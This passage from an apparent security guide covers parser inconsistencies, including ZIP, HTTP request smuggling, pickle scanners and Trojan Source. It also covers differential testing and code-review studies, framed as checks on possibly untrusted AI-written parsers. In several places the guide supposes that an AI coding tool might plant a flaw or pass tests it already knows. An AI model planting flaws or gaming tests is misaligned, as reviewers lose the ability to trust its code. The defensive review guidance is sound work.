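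Web addresses can also repeat a parameter. Go's standard library returns the first value, while Django, a Python framework, returns the last. Ali and Smith found both behaviors in the projects' documentation, so neither is a mistake. But if a developer asks an AI tool to rewrite a Django service in Go, the new code could use a different value even if it looks like a faithful translation. A test with one value per parameter would pass in both versions.

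Ali and Smith cite research that found some email programs, when given a message with more than one "From" field, verified the address in one and displayed the address in another. Certificates with several common names caused similar inconsistencies.

The safest response is to reject duplicates. Ali and Smith caution that this can itself create an inconsistency if some components reject duplicates and others accept them. A strict parser at the entrance protects the components behind it only if every message passes through it, so the reviewer should check for other routes, such as an internal service that sends messages directly to the second component.

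The usual sign in the code is that one component stores the pairs in a dictionary while the other searches a list for the first match. This difference caused the Android flaw.

### What a person sees and what the machine reads

Ali and Smith extend the idea of a parser inconsistency to people. A person looking at a screen also interprets the input, and may reach a different conclusion than the program does.

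The most important example for a code reviewer is Trojan Source, which Boucher and Anderson described in 2021. Unicode includes invisible control characters for displaying left-to-right and right-to-left scripts together. They change the order in which characters appear on the screen but not their order in the file. Someone can put these control characters in source code so that a reviewer sees one program while the compiler, which follows the order in the file, builds another.

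Any review done by reading code on a screen is vulnerable to this. The control characters have legitimate uses in text that includes Arabic or Hebrew, so finding them doesn't prove anything is wrong. But few codebases need them, and an automated check can search the stored file and block any change that contains them until someone has examined it. An editor that shows them as symbols also helps.

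The same kind of confusion can mislead ordinary users. In a malware campaign that HP reported in 2022, attackers hid a Word document inside a PDF and gave it a file name that read like part of a sentence saying the file was safe. When the PDF reader asked users whether to open the file, the name blended into the warning. A PDF viewer can also still show a document as signed after a later edit, and a person may assume that the signature covers the edit. If an AI-written change displays names or messages from outside the program, the reviewer should check that users can tell them apart from the program's own text.

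### Ambiguous specifications

Sometimes the rules themselves leave room for disagreement. Two programmers can both follow the specification carefully and produce parsers that differ.

In one small example, some programs reject an underscore after the @ sign in an email address, while others, including Python's standard library, accept it. Whether it is allowed depends on three specifications, which cover email addresses, domain names and host names. Domain names may contain underscores but host names may not, and Ali and Smith found developers arguing online about which rule applied.

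ZIP archives have much more serious ambiguities. *My ZIP isn't your ZIP* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 ZIP parsers written in 19 programming languages. Almost all of the 1,225 possible pairs disagreed on some archives. The paper identified 14 kinds of ambiguity, ten of them new, and attributed them to an imprecise specification.

They also demonstrated five realistic ways the disagreements could cause harm. These included getting past email security scanners, changing the apparent contents of an office document, impersonating an extension for a popular code editor, and altering a signed Java package without failing the signature check in Spring Boot, a Java application framework. The makers of Go, LibreOffice and Spring Boot each issued a CVE record as a result.

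This means that two different ZIP parsers used in one security decision almost certainly disagree about something. A checker has little reason to confirm that they differ before asking what would happen if they did.

These ambiguities are slow to disappear. Alpha-Omega (2025), a project that funds open-source security work, explains that programs keep supporting old features and bugs in archive formats so that old files still open. It reports several ZIP and tar flaws in Python and its packaging system since 2024. One, described in SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-8291*, let an attacker get files past a scanner by making an archive that Python's built-in ZIP module read differently from other ZIP tools. Python's developers have since patched it.

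A team that has to use an ambiguous format can write narrower rules for its own system that define which input is valid and what each disputed feature means. Every component can then reject input that breaks those rules. The rules may exclude some files that the official specification allows, so the team needs to check whether its users depend on them.

### Finding the kinds in the CWE catalogue

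A checker who wants more examples will probably turn to the CWE catalogue. MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) announced version 5.0, which lists 956 weaknesses, on 28 October. Three entries cover most of the flaws described here, but none exactly matches the idea of a parser inconsistency.

The closest category is "Interpretation Conflict", which MITRE's *CWE-436* defines as a case in which "Product A handles inputs or steps differently than Product B". The word "product" fits Android and ruby-saml poorly, because in each case both parsers belonged to one system. The entry also belongs to a broader group for interactions between components that all behave correctly. A checker that takes this literally will exclude the Rust tar flaw and every other programming error. MITRE permits the label for real flaws only after careful review, and recommends looking for a narrower one.

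"Inconsistent Interpretation of HTTP Requests", or CWE-444, is narrower. MITRE defines it as a weakness in an intermediary, such as a proxy or firewall. But according to the vulnerability record at GCVE, Microsoft used it for the Kestrel flaw, which was in the web server. That is reasonable, since a disagreement involves both sides and either could be fixed. The entry covers only HTTP, so it leaves out similar boundary errors in archive parsers.

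"Improper Input Validation", or CWE-20, covers a component that fails to check its input properly, whether or not another component reads the same input. Momot and colleagues make a similar distinction between inadequate checking and disagreement between parsers, and propose reorganizing the CWE entries. An older version of the CWE-20 entry warned that people use "input validation" to mean very different things, and MITRE discourages applying the label to real flaws. CIRCL's *CWE-20*, from Luxembourg's computer-emergency center, still lists 16,714 records with this label, while GCVE lists 289 for CWE-436. According to GCVE's *CWE-20*, people often misuse the label in reports that give little information.

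The catalogue doesn't follow Ali and Smith's classification, but some of its narrower entries correspond roughly to their causes:

| Kind | CWE entries to search |
|---|---|
| Programming errors | CWE-1284 (quantities) and CWE-1285 (positions and offsets) |
| Disputed delimiters | CWE-444 (HTTP requests) and CWE-626 (null bytes) |
| Nested formats | CWE-1286 (invalid syntax) and CWE-116 (unsafe output) |
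| Differing canonical forms | CWE-1289 (equivalent inputs) and CWE-179 (validating too early) |
| Ignored meaning | CWE-437 (unknown features of another component) and CWE-650 (HTTP methods) |
| Duplicate keys | CWE-1288 (consistency within an input) |
| Person and machine | CWE-450 (ambiguous user interfaces), a poor match |
| Ambiguous specifications | CWE-436 and CWE-1471 (parser differentials) |

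CWE-450 is a poor match for cases where a user misinterprets what a program displays, because it covers programs that misinterpret what a user enters. GCVE's *CWE-450* lists only three records. One, a 2022 flaw that let attackers manipulate links and other content in Cisco's Webex messaging app, does resemble the cases above.

CWE-1471, "Insufficiently Controlled Parser Differential", uses the research term "parser differential". It is probably new in version 5.0, since it has a higher number than another entry introduced in that release. The entry should eventually make these flaws easier to find, but older records won't have the label unless someone adds it.

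Parser inconsistencies are currently filed under several different labels. The official record lists the tar flaw under CWE-843, "type confusion", which usually describes a program that treats data in memory as the wrong type. SentinelOne lists the Python ZIP flaw under CWE-1285. *13.1.1 All application components use the same encodings and parsers*, an item in a checklist from the web security nonprofit OWASP, deals directly with parser inconsistencies but refers readers to CWE-116. A checker should therefore search by format, library name and terms such as "smuggling" and "desynchronization", as well as by CWE number.

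The scattered labels also make it hard to tell whether these flaws are becoming more common. Radical Notion's *CWE-436*, a page that collects vulnerability records, lists 114 new records under that entry for part of 2026, against five for all of 2025. More people may be finding parser inconsistencies, or more may be using the label. It isn't possible to tell which from these figures, and they omit flaws filed elsewhere.

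### Signs and fixes

The signs below tell a reviewer where to look more closely. Most of them also appear in sound code.

| Kind | Sign in the code | Example | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming error | Hand-written arithmetic on lengths or positions, or two fields that give the same size | Rust tar libraries (CVE-2025-62518) | Use the correct size, and check that the two fields are consistent |
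| Disputed delimiter | Text that passes between languages with different end markers, or a server that tolerates malformed requests | ASP.NET Core (CVE-2025-55315) | Install the patched version, and reject unclear boundaries at both the proxy and the server |
| Nested formats | A check on the outer structure only, or messages built by joining strings | Zoom chat messages (CVE-2022-25235) | Validate the lowest layer first, and build messages with a library |
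| Differing canonical forms | A comparison before decoding, or two components that each convert the input | F5's management interface (CVE-2020-5902) | Convert before checking, with the same rules in both components |
| Ignored meaning | A header or optional feature that only one component supports | GitLab's method override | Turn the feature off, or make the first component refuse it |
| Duplicate keys | A dictionary in one component and a first-match search in the other | Repeated names in JSON | Reject duplicates before any component uses the values |
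| Person and machine | Invisible control characters in source code, or outside text inside the program's own messages | Trojan Source | Block or display the characters, and mark outside text clearly |
| Ambiguous specification | Two libraries reading a format whose rules leave choices open | ZIP archives | Write narrower rules and enforce them in every component |

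## Testing two parsers against each other

The checker uses the known kinds of inconsistency to guess where two parsers might disagree, then uses differential testing to find out whether they do. Differential testing compares the parsers' results on the same inputs. The checker doesn't need to know the right result in advance, because it's worth investigating whenever two components of one system parse an input differently.

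Ordinary fuzzers are a poor substitute for comparing parsers because they usually detect only crashes, memory errors and hangs, and most parser inconsistencies cause none of these. *ParDiff* (Zheng, Shi and colleagues, 2024) describes a flaw in FRRouting, a set of programs that help routers find paths through a network. One of its parsers checked a length field too loosely, so while reading one message it could take bytes from the next. Both messages were in the same block of memory, which the program was allowed to read, so the parser returned a wrong value instead of crashing. Another implementation of the same protocol rejected the faulty message, and comparing the two exposed the error.

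### A toy example

Suppose a record has two fields, each with a key (a or b) and a value (0 or 1). There are four possible fields, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 possible records. Three programs read these records and differ only when a key appears twice. The first-copy reader keeps the first value, the last-copy reader keeps the last, and the strict reader rejects the record.

| Records | Number | First-copy reader | Last-copy reader | Strict reader |
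|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two different keys | 8 | Accepts | Accepts, same result | Accepts, same result |
| Same key twice, same value | 4 | Accepts | Accepts, same result | Rejects |
| Same key twice, different values | 4 | Accepts, keeps the first value | Accepts, keeps the last value | Rejects |

The first-copy and last-copy readers agree on whether to accept each of the 16 records, so a tester has to compare the values they return to find the four disagreements. These disagreements are a small-scale version of the Android Master Key flaw.

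The strict reader disagrees with each of the others on eight records. On four of those records, the disagreement is not a flaw, because the repeated values are identical and it makes no difference which copy a program keeps.

A careless test can miss real disagreements or report false ones. If the test records come from a grammar that requires two different keys, they will include only the eight ordinary records, on which all three readers agree. If one reader prints keys alphabetically and another prints them in the order they arrived, comparing the printed text will raise four false alarms, one for each record with b before a.

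Real formats have far too many inputs to try them all. With 1,000 possible keys instead of two, only one in 2,000 random records would repeat a key with different values. A generator that sometimes copies a field and changes its value would produce such a record much sooner.

### Choosing the parsers and the inputs

The inventory lists the pairs to test. The checker should run each parser with the same version and settings as the live system. A third parser, preferably one derived from different code, helps show which of the two is unusual and may expose an error they share.

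Kivalo and Ginzboorg (2026), in *Cross-language fuzzing framework for JSON parsers*, tested 41 JSON parsers from ten programming languages and two database engines. They report exploitable discrepancies in 59.7% of parser pairs. They also audited about 20 open-source projects that used these parsers and found three ways to bypass input validation and five flaws that could take a service down.

A generator can then build test inputs from the format's grammar, so that they pass the parser's early checks and reach its more complicated code. It can also mutate existing inputs by making small changes. Mutation is better at producing malformed inputs.

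In *dippy_gram*, Kallus and Smith (2023) did both to test web-address parsers. Their program started with 200 addresses from a browser engine's test suite and mutated them by replacing, deleting or inserting bytes, or by swapping one grammatical part of an address for another. It recorded which paths each input took through the parsers' code. If an input led any parser down a new path without causing a disagreement, the program kept it for further mutation. It reported new inputs that caused a disagreement but didn't mutate them, to avoid filling the results with variations on the same flaw.

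The program could swap the parts of an address only if the address fitted its grammar. A strict grammar ruled out many malformed addresses, while a very loose one would have produced addresses with little structure. Kallus and Smith used the full official grammar and concluded that a somewhat looser one might have been better. That seems right for this purpose, since many known inconsistencies involve input that both parsers should have rejected.

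Test inputs can also come from real files. In *Corpus-wide Analysis of Parser Behaviors via a Format Analysis Workbench*, Menon and Woods ran 20 parsers on 1,040,628 PDF files, which took four machines about 13 days. In a sample of 10,000 files, 422 looked significantly different in two common PDF programs, mostly because their embedded fonts were labeled incorrectly. Ordinary files seldom contain an attacker's tricks, but they show which disagreements users already encounter and which files would stop working if a team made its parser stricter.

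### Comparing the results

Earlier fuzzers of this type compared only whether each program succeeded or failed. Kallus and Smith also compared how each parser divided up the address. The six Python parsers they tested all accepted one malformed address but disagreed about its parts, so comparing only acceptance would have missed the disagreement. By the time the paper appeared, developers had fixed four of the bugs, including two in Python's standard library.

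The tester has to put the parsers' results into a common form before comparing them, since one parser may return a C structure and another a Python dictionary. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *VUPER*, tested parsers for a compact format that mobile networks and connected vehicles use, and converted the results to JSON. This conversion can introduce errors. In one case, they traced apparent disagreements to a bug in a parser's JSON converter and fixed it.

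The researchers couldn't easily extract values from the parsers inside Samsung and Google phones, so for those parsers they compared the number of bits each one consumed. This comparison detects a parser that puts the end of a field in the wrong place, but it misses cases where two parsers read the same bits as different values.

A converter can also remove differences that the test should find. If it puts a parser's results into a dictionary, for example, it may discard duplicate keys before the comparison. The checker should therefore run the whole test on a pair with a known disagreement, such as the first-copy and last-copy readers, and confirm that the test reports it.

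### Reducing and sorting disagreements

A fuzzer may produce thousands of long inputs that all trigger the same flaw. *Chai* (2026), which describes an AI system that looks for misuse of cryptography, gives a simple way to reduce each input. The system first repeats the test, because a disagreement that doesn't recur may come from random behavior in one of the programs. It then undoes its changes to the input one at a time, rerunning the test after each, and leaves a change out if the same disagreement occurs without it. Every change in the final input is needed to produce the disagreement.

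In the toy format, a record with 20 fields would shrink to two fields with the same key and different values. At that size, the cause of the disagreement is usually obvious, and the checker can group inputs that reduce to the same case.

The checker then has to decide which disagreements affect security. The inventory already shows whether an outsider can send this kind of input and whether one component relies on the other's decision about it, so the checker only has to confirm whether the particular input reaches both components unchanged. A disagreement can affect security even if the specification permits it, as it does for duplicate names in ZIP archives.

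An AI model can help sort the disagreements. *CornerCase* (2026) describes a system that gives a model small batches of them, along with each program's configuration. The model explains each disagreement and scores from 0 to 10 how likely it is to be a real bug. Some turn out to be misconfiguration. The score is a reasonable way to choose what to read first, but if the checker suspects that an AI planted a flaw, a low score from a similar model is not a good reason to discard a disagreement. If the two parsers protect a login or a signature check, somebody should record why each disagreement is harmless.

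### Pickle files and their scanners

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and people often use it to share machine-learning models. A pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and a malicious one can run an attacker's code on the computer that loads it. Hugging Face, a site where people publish models, therefore scans pickle files and warns users about dangerous ones.

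Python comes with three programs that parse these files. Two, one written in Python and one in C, load the files. The third, pickletools, lists a file's instructions without carrying them out. Every public scanner that Applegate and Kellas (2026) knew of when they wrote *PICKLEFUZZER* relies on pickletools. If pickletools stops with an error on a file that a loader accepts, the scanner can miss whatever the file does.

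Pickle has no official specification, so Applegate and Kellas read the three parsers and wrote their own grammar. Their fuzzer generated random files of up to 20 instructions, varied settings such as the text encoding, and gave each file to all three parsers. When a file tried to import other code, the fuzzer substituted a harmless stand-in, which kept conditions the same for every test.

It recorded whether each parser raised an error, but ignored the type of error because the parsers don't use the types consistently. It also compared what the two loaders held in memory at the end. Applegate and Kellas had to modify the loaders slightly to get this information. They then removed memory addresses, which change between runs and would have caused false alarms.

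In a week, the fuzzer found more than 42 million files on which the parsers disagreed about whether there was an error, and 1,500 on which the loaders disagreed about the contents. These files revealed 13 distinct discrepancies, all of which appeared in the first six minutes. A 12-hour run with much larger inputs found one more. Four of the 14 could get a malicious file past a scanner. Python's developers had released six fixes by the time of publication, but decided some of the other discrepancies weren't worth the extra checks.

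Applegate and Kellas also had a researcher examine the parsers by hand for about 60 hours without seeing the fuzzer's results. Like the fuzzer, the researcher found 14 discrepancies. Ten were the same, so each method missed four that the other found. The four the researcher missed had no security impact, but one of the four the fuzzer missed could help a file get past a scanner. It involved a very large number, which the fuzzer never happened to generate.

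This comparison involved only one researcher, so it is weak evidence about how people compare with fuzzers in general. But it suggests that once a fuzzer has gone hours without finding anything new, the checker will probably learn more by changing the limits on the fuzzer's inputs, or by reading the code, than by letting it run for the rest of the week.

### Web servers and proxies

*The HTTP Garden* (Kallus, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 30 web servers and about 20 proxies and similar services. Earlier tools mostly examined the requests that proxies sent out. *The HTTP Garden* also recorded how each server interpreted a request, because the worst errors are often in the servers and don't show in the proxy's output. It tested sequences of requests as well as single ones, since some flaws appear only when several requests share a connection.

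Nearly every pair of servers disagrees about something, so the researchers used two filters to find the disagreements that might matter. A disagreement is "meaningful" if the optional parts of the web standard don't explain it. A script first identified each server's permitted quirks by sending it a set of test requests. A disagreement is "durable" if two servers still disagree about the request after at least one proxy in the collection has forwarded it. This filter removes malformed requests that every proxy would correct or reject.

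For each remaining request, the system made a table of which pairs of servers disagreed. It grouped requests with identical tables, since they probably had the same cause. The researchers found 122 distinct discrepancies. Developers had patched 68 by the time of the paper, and the researchers considered 39 exploitable.

Several of the flaws came from an ordinary line of code that calls Python's standard function for turning text into a whole number. Besides digits, the function accepts surrounding spaces, a plus sign and, since version 3.6, underscores. The web standard allows none of these in a message length. Three popular Python servers used the function for lengths and have since fixed the problem. Kallus and Smith had already found that the same function caused errors in the port numbers of web addresses. An AI tool could easily write this line too, so a reviewer should check that the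 code confirms the text is all digits before converting it.

The durability filter depends on which proxies the tester includes, so it needs care when applied to a particular system. Kallus and colleagues point out that a new server could make a harmless proxy bug exploitable. A checker should test with the system's own proxy, and repeat the test if the team replaces that proxy.

The two parsers are also worth testing again after a repair. Google and Akamai both changed their proxies to block one of the reported attacks, but the researchers found that neither change was enough.

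Later work has found more flaws of this kind. In *The Silent Danger in HTTP*, Mu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used some information about the programs' internal behavior to guide their tests. Their work led to nine CVE records for software including Apache, Squid and Tomcat. Kallus and colleagues had reported no vulnerabilities in Tomcat. By late November 2026, CIRCL listed 766 records under the request-smuggling category. The newest was a flaw in Gunicorn, one of the three Python servers that had fixed their number handling. It affects versions from 25.2.0 up to but not including 27.0.0, so no test of an earlier version could have found it.

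### Comparing the code without running it

A static comparison examines two programs' source code instead of running them. ParDiff, the tool that found the FRRouting flaw, works in three steps:

1. It extracts the conditions that each parser imposes on a message, and ignores code that has nothing to do with parsing.
2. It turns these conditions into a finite-state machine, which is a map of the stages a parser can pass through and what the input must contain to move from one to the next.
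3. It lines up the two machines and uses an automated solver to check whether each pair of matching conditions is equivalent. If a pair isn't, it reports the relevant lines of code and can produce an example input.

Zheng and colleagues applied the tool to 14 network protocols, with two C implementations of each. It took about 50 seconds per protocol and reported 264 differences. Of these, 132 came from 41 distinct bugs, 25 of which developers had confirmed. Another 113 came from choices that the protocol allows, and 19 were mistakes by the tool. The reported precision of 92.8% counts the permitted choices as correct results, but for a developer who wanted only bugs, half of the reports would have been useful. Each report pointed to an average of about three lines of code, so a wrong one is fairly quick to dismiss.

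Zheng and colleagues also tested ten of the protocols with a differential fuzzer called DPIFuzz. ParDiff found 40 bugs in these protocols. DPIFuzz found 25 over three 24-hour runs, and only 12 of those appeared in all three runs. A single fuzzer run that finds no bugs is therefore weak evidence that two parsers agree.

ParDiff missed five of the 25 bugs that the fuzzer found, because it stops comparing a path through the code at the first difference it finds there. ParDiff also needs the source code of both parsers, and it was tested only on C programs. A team with a Go proxy in front of a Ruby application would have to use a fuzzer or read the code.

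### What a clean result can miss

A differential test that finds no differences shows only that the parsers agreed on the inputs the tester tried, in the respects the tester compared. No program can decide for every pair of parsers whether they always agree, though one can for simpler formats.

The checker should first use a coverage tool, which records every line that runs, to see which parts of the code the tests reached. If some lines in an AI-written parser never ran after millions of inputs, the checker should read them to find out what they are for. Either the generator needs to produce another kind of input, or the lines may not belong there.

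Coverage doesn't help when two components build the same structure but interpret it differently. In the toy example, both readers could return the value 1 for key a, while one program takes 1 to mean "allow" and the other "block". Comparing the parsers' output would never reveal this difference. GitLab's method-override flaw was another example. To catch such cases, the test has to compare what the system ends up doing, such as which account it logs in or which file it saves.

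Parsers can also share an error. To deal with this, Zhou and colleagues built a reference parser and a matching program that writes messages, and proved mathematically that the two are consistent. They then compared 11 existing parsers with the reference and found 20 kinds of departure from the standard. Four of these occurred in all 11 parsers, so comparing the parsers only with one another would have missed them. None of the four was a vulnerability in itself, but parsers could also share a more serious error.

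The proof doesn't guarantee that the reference follows the standard. The people who wrote the reference could have misread a rule or left one out, and they acknowledge this. The work also took four to five person-months, which is a lot for most teams. For a simple internal format, a short strict reader like the one in the toy example may be enough.

A reference parser can be too strict to deploy. When Zhou and colleagues tried theirs on recorded mobile traffic, it rejected 3,906 of one operator's 18,499 messages. The rejected messages included default values that the standard says to omit, and all the other parsers accepted them. The rejections were correct under the standard, but a phone using the reference parser would have lost about a fifth of that operator's messages.

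### Holding an AI-written parser to an existing one

When an AI tool rewrites a parser, developers can test the new version against the old one. The developers of Ladybird, a new web browser, did this in early 2026 when they moved their parser and compiler for JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, from C++ to Rust (Kling, 2026, *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*). Kling directed two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, with hundreds of small prompts, and the agents produced about 25,000 lines of code in two weeks.

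Kling required the new code's output to match the old code's byte for byte, in both the parser's structures and the compiled code built from them. The new version caused no new failures in 52,898 tests from test262, a public JavaScript test suite, or in 12,461 of Ladybird's own. Kling also browsed the web running both versions together and checked that they produced identical output for every script they processed.

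Exact equality is a good rule for checking an untrusted rewrite, because nobody has to judge whether a small difference is harmless. But it makes the Rust code harder to read, because the code follows the patterns of the old C++ code, and Kling says it needs cleaning up. The Rust code also preserves the old parser's mistakes. Ordinary websites rarely contain the kind of malformed script that an attacker would write, so anyone checking a replacement for a security parser should also compare the two parsers on generated inputs.

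Ladybird (2026) kept the old C++ code as a reference only until March, when it deleted all of it, roughly 20,000 lines, and began to simplify what remained. This makes sense for a project that doesn't want to maintain two compilers, but the cleanup can introduce new differences. To catch them, a team can keep the old parser in its test system for a while, or at least save its output for a large collection of inputs.

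If there is no old parser, a public conformance suite, which is a set of inputs with the correct result for each, can take its place. *swift-justhtml* (Willison, 2025) lists four HTML parsers, in Python, JavaScript, OCaml and Swift, that people built with coding agents and the same suite, html5lib-tests. Willison says the suite has become the standard way to test whether HTML parsers agree.

The Python parser, JustHTML, was the first of the four. Its developer, Emil Stenström, writes in Friendly Bit's *How I wrote JustHTML using coding agents* that he told an agent to keep working until the tests passed. The parser passed less than 1% of them at first and eventually passed them all. Stenström ran the same tests on other parsers and found that none passed more than 90%.

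Stenström then had the agent delete code that no test had run, which cut one part of the parser from 786 lines to 453. This is also a precaution against an untrusted author, because it removes any unexplained special case that the tests don't reach. But it can also remove a rarely needed safety check, and it doesn't reveal checks the author never wrote. Stenström worried that the agent had removed too much, so the agent wrote a fuzzer and fixed the crashes it found until the parser could process 3 million generated pages without crashing.

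These tests missed a flaw in JustHTML's sanitizer, which removes content that could be used to attack the reader. GitLab's *GHSA-r758-8hxw-4845* (2026), an advisory dated 8 April, describes how, under some custom settings, the sanitized page looked safe but became dangerous when a browser parsed it again. The default settings were safe. OSV's *CVE-2026-5751* (2026) rates the flaw as medium severity, and version 1.14.0 fixed it. OSV's *GHSA-vrx2-77f2-ww34* describes further cases that version 1.17.0 fixed on 19 April.

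The advisories don't attribute the vulnerabilities to the coding agent or the deleted lines. The conformance tests checked how JustHTML parsed a page, and the fuzzer checked whether it crashed, but neither checked how a browser would parse JustHTML's output. A differential test could do this by sanitizing generated pages, parsing the results with a browser's parser, and comparing the parsed content with what JustHTML was supposed to keep.

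Comparing JustHTML with html5ever, an existing Rust parser, would be a weaker test because Stenström restarted the project partway through and had the agent work from html5ever's code.

A public suite is also weak against a planted flaw, because the model that writes the parser can read the tests and may already know them from its training. The checker should generate some inputs after the code is finished and keep them from the model. Someone else, or at least a different model, should write the program that compares the results, because a program that checks only whether both parsers accept an input could pass a parser that returns the wrong values. The checker can then add the reduced input behind each disagreement to the permanent test suite and run it whenever either parser changes.

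## Reviewing the code: what people and AI reviewers notice

Differential tests compare only what the tester thought to compare, so somebody still has to read the code. A reader can notice that two components interpret the same value differently, or that a change lets outsiders reach an old parser. The closest evidence on how often reviewers notice such problems comes from two experiments led by Larissa Braz of the University of Zurich, which used ordinary security flaws rather than parser inconsistencies.

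### A familiar flaw and an unfamiliar one

For *Why Don’t Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people to review about 140 lines of Java that managed employees' vacations, without telling them that the study was about security. 105 of the reviewers had at least three years of professional experience.

Each participant received one of two versions of the program. One built a database query by joining an employee number to a piece of text, which allowed SQL injection. The other let employees buy extra vacation days but didn't check that the number of days was positive, so an employee who "bought" a negative number would receive money. Both versions also contained an ordinary bug, which helped show whether participants were taking the task seriously.

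After the first review, the researchers told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again.

| Result | SQL injection | Unchecked number of days |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 80 | 66 |
| Found it in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found it after the warning | 13 | 7 |
| Never found it | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

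(The paper's text gives 18% for the 14 reviewers, but 14 out of 66 is 21%.)

In the study by Braz and colleagues, 65% of reviewers found the SQL injection, about three times the 21% in the comparison group. The paper describes SQL injection as seven times more likely to be found, but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares 52 finders per 28 non-finders with 14 finders per 52 non-finders.

The SQL injection and the vacation calculation flaw both came from a failure to check input, and similar checks would have fixed them. But participants recognized SQL injection from training or past work, and one called it a "school example". The vacation calculation didn't look like a textbook attack, so the reviewer had to imagine what a dishonest employee might type.

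A parser inconsistency is more like the vacation flaw, because a line that returns the first of two fields with the same name looks as harmless as one that multiplies days by a price. The inconsistency is probably harder to find, since the changed lines in the experiment contained everything a reviewer needed, while someone reviewing a parser may see only one of the two.

The warning seems to have helped, since 20 more people found their security flaw after it. Some might have found it on a second look anyway, and the experiment had no group that looked again without a warning for comparison. Several participants said they had first been checking whether the code worked or followed good practice. Eight mentioned mistaking the ordinary bug for the security flaw. Finding that bug had no significant effect on whether people found the flaw, but the mix-ups are still a reason to keep reading after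 the first problem.

### Instructions and checklists

The second experiment added the missing comparison group. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) randomly divided 150 participants into four groups and gave every group the same 160 lines of Java, which registered users for a website. The code had two flaws. It could write sensitive user details to an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break quickly.

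One group received no special instructions. The other three were asked to look for security problems and received a definition of a vulnerability, but nobody told them the code contained one. Two of these groups also had a checklist. One checklist had 22 items, which the researchers selected and adapted from OWASP's 78. The other had seven, all relevant to the code. Both included items that pointed to the two flaws.

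| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logging flaw | Found the password flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with 22 checklist items | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with 7 checklist items | 41 | 46% | 68% |

(For the last figure, the paper prints 61%, but its own count is 28 out of 41.)

Asking people to look for security problems made a very large difference. The paper's figure of eight times is again an odds ratio, but the difference in plain percentages is also large. A team can easily do the same by putting the request at the top of a review. It is unknown whether it would still work after many reviews.

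The checklists produced no significant further improvement. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but a large one seems unlikely. Some participants said they read the checklist only after the review or ignored it. Others didn't know enough to answer its questions, including one who judged MD5, an insecure hash function, to be a good choice.

Knowing about a specific case may help more. Only one uninstructed reviewer found the logging flaw, and that person worked at a bank that sent its staff warnings about sensitive information in logs. This is a single person, but the finding fits the 2021 result for SQL injection. A team could show reviewers the Android and ruby-saml flaws as examples before asking them to look for parser inconsistencies.

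In the 2021 study, people who reviewed code often, or thought about vulnerabilities when writing their own, were more likely to find the flaw. Years of professional experience made no significant difference. In the 2022 study, people who spent longer on the review found the logging flaw more often, and people with longer interruptions found it less often.

Neither experiment shows how often reviewers would catch planted parser inconsistencies. The researchers chose flaws that a developer could reasonably recognize, and nobody tried to make them look innocent. The participants were volunteers reading unfamiliar code, while a team's own reviewers know their system and have more at stake. Every version also contained a flaw, so the experiments couldn't measure how often an alert reviewer would reject a change without one. A team can estimate both rates for its own reviewers by planting flaws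 in some of the changes they review.

### Why one change at a time is a poor fit

Most teams review code as a diff, which shows the lines a change adds or removes. This works well when the flaw is in those lines, but with a parser inconsistency, the second parser is usually somewhere else. It may be in an old file the change doesn't touch, in a library, or in a proxy that another team runs.

In ruby-saml, one function called both parsers. If the calls had been in separate services, a reviewer reading changes to one service would have had no reason to think about the parser in the other.

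For *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022), Braz and Bacchelli interviewed ten developers and surveyed 182 people. Respondents found it hard to spot interactions between parts of the code that could affect security. Eight mentioned third-party libraries as a problem because the library's code is often not in the project for reviewers to check. Some pointed out that certain vulnerabilities appear only when the program runs.

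The survey also helps explain why simply asking reviewers to look for security problems had such an effect. When Braz and Bacchelli asked what kinds of problems people looked for in reviews, only nine of the 182 mentioned security. Once they were asked about security, 111 said they always considered it. These answers are self-reported, and the second figure is probably too high. Lack of training or knowledge was the most common difficulty, with 44 mentions.

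If an AI tool writes a second parser, the diff may contain complete, tidy code with its own tests but no reference to the older parser, an omission that is easy to overlook.

### The same mistake in Apache and nginx

Two flaws in web servers show what a reviewer can gain by looking beyond the diff, because the second closely resembled the first. Each was a programming error inside one parser, not an inconsistency between parsers.

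When a web request arrives in chunks, the server has to convert each chunk's size from text into a number. In June 2002, the Apache web server's developers warned on the Bugtraq security mailing list that errors in this step could let attackers crash the server and, on some platforms, possibly run their own code. In May 2013, the developers of nginx, a web server that can also act as a proxy, announced a similar flaw. According to NVD's *CVE-2013-2028*, a very large chunk size caused nginx to mishandle the number's sign and then write past the end of a block of memory.

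Clients could reach the nginx flaw for a little over five months before the nginx team disclosed it. In *nginx-1.3.9*, Dounin (2012) listed reading chunked requests from clients as a new feature on 27 November 2012. The team published the flaw on 7 May 2013, crediting Greg MacManus of iSIGHT Partners Labs (Dounin, *nginx security advisory (CVE-2013-2028)*, 2013). Momot and colleagues are therefore misleading when they write that the flaw took more than ten years to discover, even though experts thoroughly understood the Apache one in 2002. The ten years are the gap between the two flaws, which is still a long time for programmers to remain able to make the same kind of mistake.

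The paper also misprints both CVE numbers. It calls the nginx flaw CVE-2012-2028, but INCIBE's *CVE-2012-2028* (2012) describes a flaw in Adobe Photoshop. The correct number is CVE-2013-2028. For the Apache flaw, the paper gives CVE-2002-3092 instead of CVE-2002-0392, the number in both the official record at GCVE (2003) and Apache's advisory.

Momot and colleagues blame the structure of nginx's parser for hiding the error. The parser was a hand-written finite-state machine in a file of about 2,300 lines. The file had 57 "switch" statements, each of which chooses the next action from a list of cases, and 272 of those cases tested for a single character. The code mixed the rules for every part of a request, so an auditor couldn't easily separate the rules for chunk sizes and compare them with the standard. This is the researchers' judgment, not a measurement, and MacManus did find the flaw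 within months. But a reviewer who can't match a parser's code to the rules of its format has good reason to object, even without finding an error.

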